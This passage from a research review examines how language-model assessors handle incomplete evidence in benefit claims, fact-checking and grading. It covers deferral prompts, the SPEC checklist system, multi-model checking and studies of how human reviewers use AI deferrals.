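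One remedy is to first calibrate the model's confidence figures against how often it was right on past cases. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) does this before applying Chow's rule to a model that answers questions from medical databases. Calibration can correct a model that is always overconfident by a similar amount, but it can't help much if right and wrong verdicts come with nearly the same confidence, as they did in Xu's test of conflicting evidence.

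Even with perfect probabilities, Chow's rule wouldn't be sufficient for incomplete files, because a verdict can be very likely and still lack a fact that the law requires. Penalties for guessing are insufficient for the same reason. The database study's scoring addresses this by giving a full point for abstaining when a question has no answer and nothing for abstaining when it has one, so an assessor has a reason to find out whether a question has an answer.

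### Telling the model when to defer

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Afane and colleagues told three of the systems in the Colorado test to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to say what was missing, and not to assume unstated facts. They also told the systems to go through each legal requirement, check deadlines and thresholds such as the severity of misconduct, and apply the relevant case law. To prevent needless deferrals, they had the systems assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify unless the file stated otherwise.

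| System | Correct on complete cases, before → after | Deferred on incomplete cases, before → after | Correct overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% → 90% | 8% → 44% | 42% → 64% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% → 88% | 15% → 65% | 48% → 75% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% → 68% | 30% → 90% | 54% → 80% |

GPT 5.2 improved most on incomplete files but lost 17 points on complete ones. It correctly deferred on about 83 more incomplete files and got about 19 fewer complete files right. If each correct answer counts equally, the new prompt raises GPT 5.2's accuracy when more than about 22% of files are incomplete and lowers it otherwise. More than half of the files in this benchmark are incomplete, so its overall accuracy rose.

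Sonnet 4.5 improved on both complete and incomplete cases, though its gain on complete ones was only about seven files and could be due to chance. It still decided more than half of the incomplete cases, even though the prompt told it not to. The same prompt therefore left one model too cautious and another too ready to decide, so a team that changes models would need to retest its prompt.

The Colorado team also tested five established methods for improving a model's reasoning, all with GPT 5.2. Chain-of-thought has the model reason step by step, and tree-of-thoughts has it explore several lines of reasoning. Self-consistency takes the consensus of several attempts. In Reflexion, the model criticises and revises its own answer, and in multi-agent debate, several copies of the model argue with each other. The team ran each method with the improved prompt, then again with added instructions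 to look systematically for gaps.

| Method | Complete | Incomplete | Complete, with gap instructions | Incomplete, with gap instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 87% | 57% | 74% | 87% |
| Tree-of-thoughts | 81% | 64% | 53% | 96% |
| Self-consistency | 85% | 58% | 72% | 84% |
| Reflexion | 84% | 56% | 50% | 91% |
| Multi-agent debate | 76% | 49% | 50% | 87% |

Without the gap instructions, all five methods deferred much less than the improved prompt alone, which had reached 90%. Afane and colleagues don't explain the drop. It resembles the finding that reasoning models often notice missing information but work out an answer anyway, since every extra step is another chance to supply what is missing.

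The gap instructions caused the opposite problem. With them, tree-of-thoughts deferred on nearly every incomplete case but got only about half of the complete ones right. None of the ten combinations did well on both kinds of case. Chain-of-thought with gap instructions came closest, but its overall accuracy of 81% was only one percentage point higher than that of the improved prompt alone.

### Listing the requirements first

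The team's own system, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), treats whether the file is complete and who wins as separate questions. It first retrieves the relevant passages from the state's statutes and guidance, keeping multi-part rules intact. A planning model then writes case-specific instructions for three further steps. A model carries out each step with the results of the earlier steps in its prompt.

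1. The first step extracts the requirements R from the guidance. It lists what the statute requires, what the adjudicator should consider, and what past cases have established, without assessing any of it.
2. The second compares R with the facts F in the file. It marks each requirement as satisfied, with a quotation, or as unaddressed. It then sorts the unaddressed items into critical gaps and points that don't matter in this case.
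3. The third reviews both lists independently. It can overturn a "satisfied" mark if the facts are legally insufficient, or remove a gap if a reader could reasonably infer the missing fact.

If a critical gap remains in G, the system answers "inconclusive" and names it. Otherwise it decides.

In the pay-cut case, the first list would include an unreasonable cut, an objection by the claimant and a refusal to accept the new terms. The old and new wages could be quoted in the second step, but the file contains no objection. The guidance on lost overtime could be set aside, because the case involves only the hourly rate. The reviewer would have to judge whether quitting within a week is enough to infer an objection. Even if it is, the file doesn't show whether the employer cut anyone else's pay, so the answer would be "inconclusive", with a question for the employer.

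Some of SPEC's rules guard against over-correction. It accepts a stated fact without proof unless another fact contradicts it. Silence counts neither for nor against a claimant. If the worker and the employer disagree on a point that decides the case, SPEC treats the disagreement as a gap. These rules matter because a checker that flags every possible omission is useless, as Sadowski and Chudziak found with their tax cases.

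SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5, was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. At least 78% of its definite answers were therefore correct, compared with about 40% for Sonnet 4.5 with the original prompt. It deferred on at least 83% of cases however many facts the team had removed, even when only a little was missing.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed or merged them one at a time.

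| Version, using Sonnet 4.5 | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Improved prompt only | 90% | 44% |
| SPEC with all three steps merged into one | 83% | 75% |
| SPEC with extraction and checking merged | 85% | 73% |
| SPEC with checking and review merged | 85% | 70% |
| SPEC with fixed instructions | 86% | 83% |
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |

Merging all three steps into one kept most of the gain over the improved prompt, which suggests that making a checklist matters more than having several models. Separating the steps added another 14 points on incomplete cases. The experiment is better evidence for keeping the steps separate than for ranking their importance. Afane and colleagues conclude that the independent reviewer contributes most, because merging it with the checker produced the lowest deferral rate, but that version did only about seven cases worse than the one with all three steps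 merged.

The balance between deciding and deferring still depended on the model. When the team ran SPEC on other models, Gemini 3 leaned towards deciding and GPT 5.2 towards deferring, as they had with the improved prompt. The team also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 4.1. All six models now have successors, and there appear to be no published results for SPEC on the newer models.

The 89% may not carry over to other work. The team that designed SPEC also wrote the test questions from the same state guidance that SPEC turns into checklists, which probably favours the system. The incomplete files were neat and only lacked facts. SPEC also costs more to run than a single prompt. The team didn't test adjudicators using it interactively.

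Overall accuracy can also be misleading when most files are incomplete. If 87% of files were incomplete, as the follow-up rate in the Colorado trial suggests, SPEC would score about 89%, GPT 5.2 with the improved prompt about 87%, and a program that always answered "inconclusive" 87%. Unlike that program, SPEC can settle most claims that have complete files and specify what is missing from the incomplete ones.

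A team assessing company policies would first have to write its own version of the list that Colorado's guidance supplied. If the question were whether a company commits to independent testing before every release, the list might contain a firm promise, a tester independent of the company, a test before release, and coverage of every release. Having to quote support for each item would make it harder for a model to count "we intend to work with external evaluators where appropriate" as such a commitment.

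### Do extra roles or a larger model help?

In a November 2026 study, Pavlíček and colleagues found that having more models check each other does not generally reduce overinterpretation, despite SPEC's success. They compared a single reading by a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, with three ways of using more computation on each of 300 claims. Two of these were using a larger model and taking the majority verdict from five runs of the small model, with the evidence in a different order each time.

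The third was the "Tribunal", the quotation-checking procedure described earlier, with two proposing models and an auditor. Software derives the verdict from the quotations that pass the audit, or abstains if none do. The team also tried combining the two methods, using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one and the single model's otherwise.

Each method read the same evidence. In the second run, described earlier, only passages written for other claims remained.

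| Method | Correct, out of 300 | Still decided without the evidence, out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B model, once | 186 | 43 | 3,754 |
| 27B model, once | 156 | 21 | 3,824 |
| 9B model, vote of five | 196 | not tested | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, all 9B | 164 | 38 | 17,244 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 153 | 25 | 17,449 |
| 9B model, with Tribunal verdicts replacing its own | 195 | about 58 | about 21,000 |

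(Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a rough measure of cost.)

Every method still gave some verdicts when the evidence was missing. The two that did so least often also got the fewest claims right when the evidence was available. Pavlíček and colleagues describe the models as becoming more or less willing to decide overall, without distinguishing between claims that have evidence and claims that lack it. The combined method got nine more claims right than the small model alone, but it also gave about 15 more verdicts when the evidence was missing.

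One claim shows why the larger model did worse. The claim was that two men, identified by name, were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't include their names. The small model accepted the claim and called the missing names a minor gap, while the 27-billion-parameter model answered "not enough information". The annotators had labelled the claim "supported", so the larger model lost a point for what may be the more careful reading. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, and the team had developed that prompt with the small model, so a different prompt might have narrowed the difference.

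The Tribunal's checks also let through an unsupported verdict and blocked a correct one. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the unrelated passages described a prank website called React 365. Both proposing models quoted it as refuting the claim, the small auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". Another claim put tourism's share of Kenya's economy at 24%, while the evidence put it at between 8.2% and 10.9%. All the Tribunals abstained, although three single models correctly refuted the claim. In at least one hearing, the models had agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a software rule blocked the verdict because the claim didn't specify a year.

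The auditor largely determined the Tribunal's outcome. Changing the proposing models affected whether the verdict was correct for only 8–10% of claims, about as much as changing the order of the evidence. Switching to an auditor of a different size affected it for 19–20%. The procedure behaved much like a second single judge and inherited that judge's tendency to decide.

Using models from different companies didn't make the errors independent either. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Agreement between two such models is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is correct, as it was in the contract experiment.

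These results don't contradict SPEC's. SPEC used much larger models and an official list of what each case required, whereas the Tribunal had no such list and assessed only what each quotation established. Pavlíček and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and ran most methods only once, so differences of a few claims mean little. The remedies Xu tested on conflicting evidence also mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another.

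### Is a simple rubric enough?

A detailed rubric might keep a model from scoring too generously. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), by RAND researchers, tested several ways of using one. Five models graded school essays, biology answers, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests, and the study compared their grades with those of human experts.

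The simplest method puts the task, the scale and a description of each score in one prompt. With it, the average gap between the model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale, was 9 to 25 percentage points smaller than with weaker graders. For the harmful requests, for example, the average gap was 9.8% for GPT-4.1 and 34.6% for Prometheus, an older open-weight model built for grading.

These reductions mainly show that a stronger model grades better. Adding a rubric doesn't explain them, because the weaker graders used the same single-rubric prompt. Comparing different methods with the same model is more useful for anyone designing an assessor. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error on two of the tasks.

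| Method | Essays | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% |
| Prompt tuned automatically on synthetic examples | 20.2% | 46.9% |

The elaborate methods made little difference at best on the essays and did much worse on the harmful requests. Dev and colleagues suggest that the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely, and that rewriting a rubric can add noise. However, checking a list of items one at a time helped smaller models on the biology questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%.

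This may not count against SPEC's checklist, because the two systems divide the work differently. RAND's method broke an overall judgement into sub-criteria and estimated how much each should count. SPEC takes its requirements from the statute, which establishes that each one matters. Checking compliance with a rule that has distinct legal elements is probably closer to SPEC's task, while judging the quality of a document is probably closer to RAND's.

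Single-rubric GPT-4.1 also did at least as well as three non-experts on the essays and three on the biology answers, at less than a thousandth of the cost. None of the tasks involved policy documents, and the models are now old. The average error ignores direction, so a lower error doesn't show that a model has become less generous. Someone using a rubric for compliance work would still need to measure signed bias. Asking for harsher scores isn't a substitute, because with GPT-4o that mostly replaced overrating with underrating.

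### What can a reviewer do with a named gap?

Since none of these methods removes every error, most organisations will want a person to check the results. A reviewer who receives the answer "eligible" has to reread the file to find out whether something is missing, whereas "inconclusive: the file doesn't state whether the claimant objected to the pay cut" lets the reviewer check that one point and ask the claimant. Afane and colleagues make this argument for SPEC, but they didn't test it on adjudicators.

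The closest supporting experiment involves debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the creditor by default, and staff spend about four minutes checking whether the papers meet more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 default judgments the court had granted. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to collect in court, and another 10% should have been for a smaller amount.

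An assistant built on GPT-4.1 checks each requirement separately. It extracts quotations, and it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after software confirms that the quotations are in the file. Sixty-six law students reviewed cases with or without it. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They caught more of the serious defects and rejected fewer valid cases over minor ones, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from greater suspicion.

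The students with the assistant were about as accurate as the assistant alone, from two points worse to three points better depending on the requirement. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. Both groups worked from a checklist, which court staff don't normally have, so the study measures only what the recommendations and quotations add to a checklist. The assistant also gives missing facts and wrong facts the same label, so a reviewer has to read its explanation to tell them apart.

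Deferring without giving a reason can itself cause harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. A prediction system, not a language model, scored each possible cause. When the system was mostly wrong about a cause, some clinicians saw its prediction and others saw only a message that the model "defers to you".

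| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that a deferral indicated neither that the condition was present nor that it was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the causes whose scores they could see. The effect appeared mainly among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before. A policy analyst could make the same mistake by reading "inconclusive" on one criterion as "no problem found".

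An earlier experiment had a better result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. People were more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. But each photograph involved only one decision, so no other predictions could draw attention away from it. A compliance review with dozens of criteria is more like the medical study.

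If a bare deferral isn't enough, the model could add a written explanation, but the evidence on these is mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test with a model's help. When the model was wrong, people recovered from its error 47.5% of the time if they saw its written reasons and 27.5% if they saw only its answer. But in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where people checked AI answers against documents, a model's explanations led them to trust it too much and made them less accurate. They worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full document, at comparable quality.

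The difference may be that a reader can test an argument about a short logic question against the question itself, whereas an explanation of a long document can take the place of reading it. For policy material, it is probably safer to show the requirement, the relevant passages and the missing fact, without a persuasive case for the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives another reason for restraint, because some forms of help with fact-checking were the most useful when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

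The Colorado trial comes closest to testing named gaps in real work, because its tool suggested topics for adjudicators to follow up. The tool did not clearly help on average, saving only four seconds per questionnaire. All eight adjudicators still rated it useful, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether such a tool works. But two of them reported that it often helped them find topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires those two wrote with it. Their work had been weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but the difference disappeared when they used it.

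Two people are too few to settle the matter, and Magesh and colleagues grouped them based on what the adjudicators said about the tool. Still, the result suggests that naming gaps helps most where a reviewer would otherwise overlook them. A direct test would give adjudicators the same incomplete files with a definite verdict, a bare "inconclusive", or an "inconclusive" that names the missing fact, and count how many files they decide too early.
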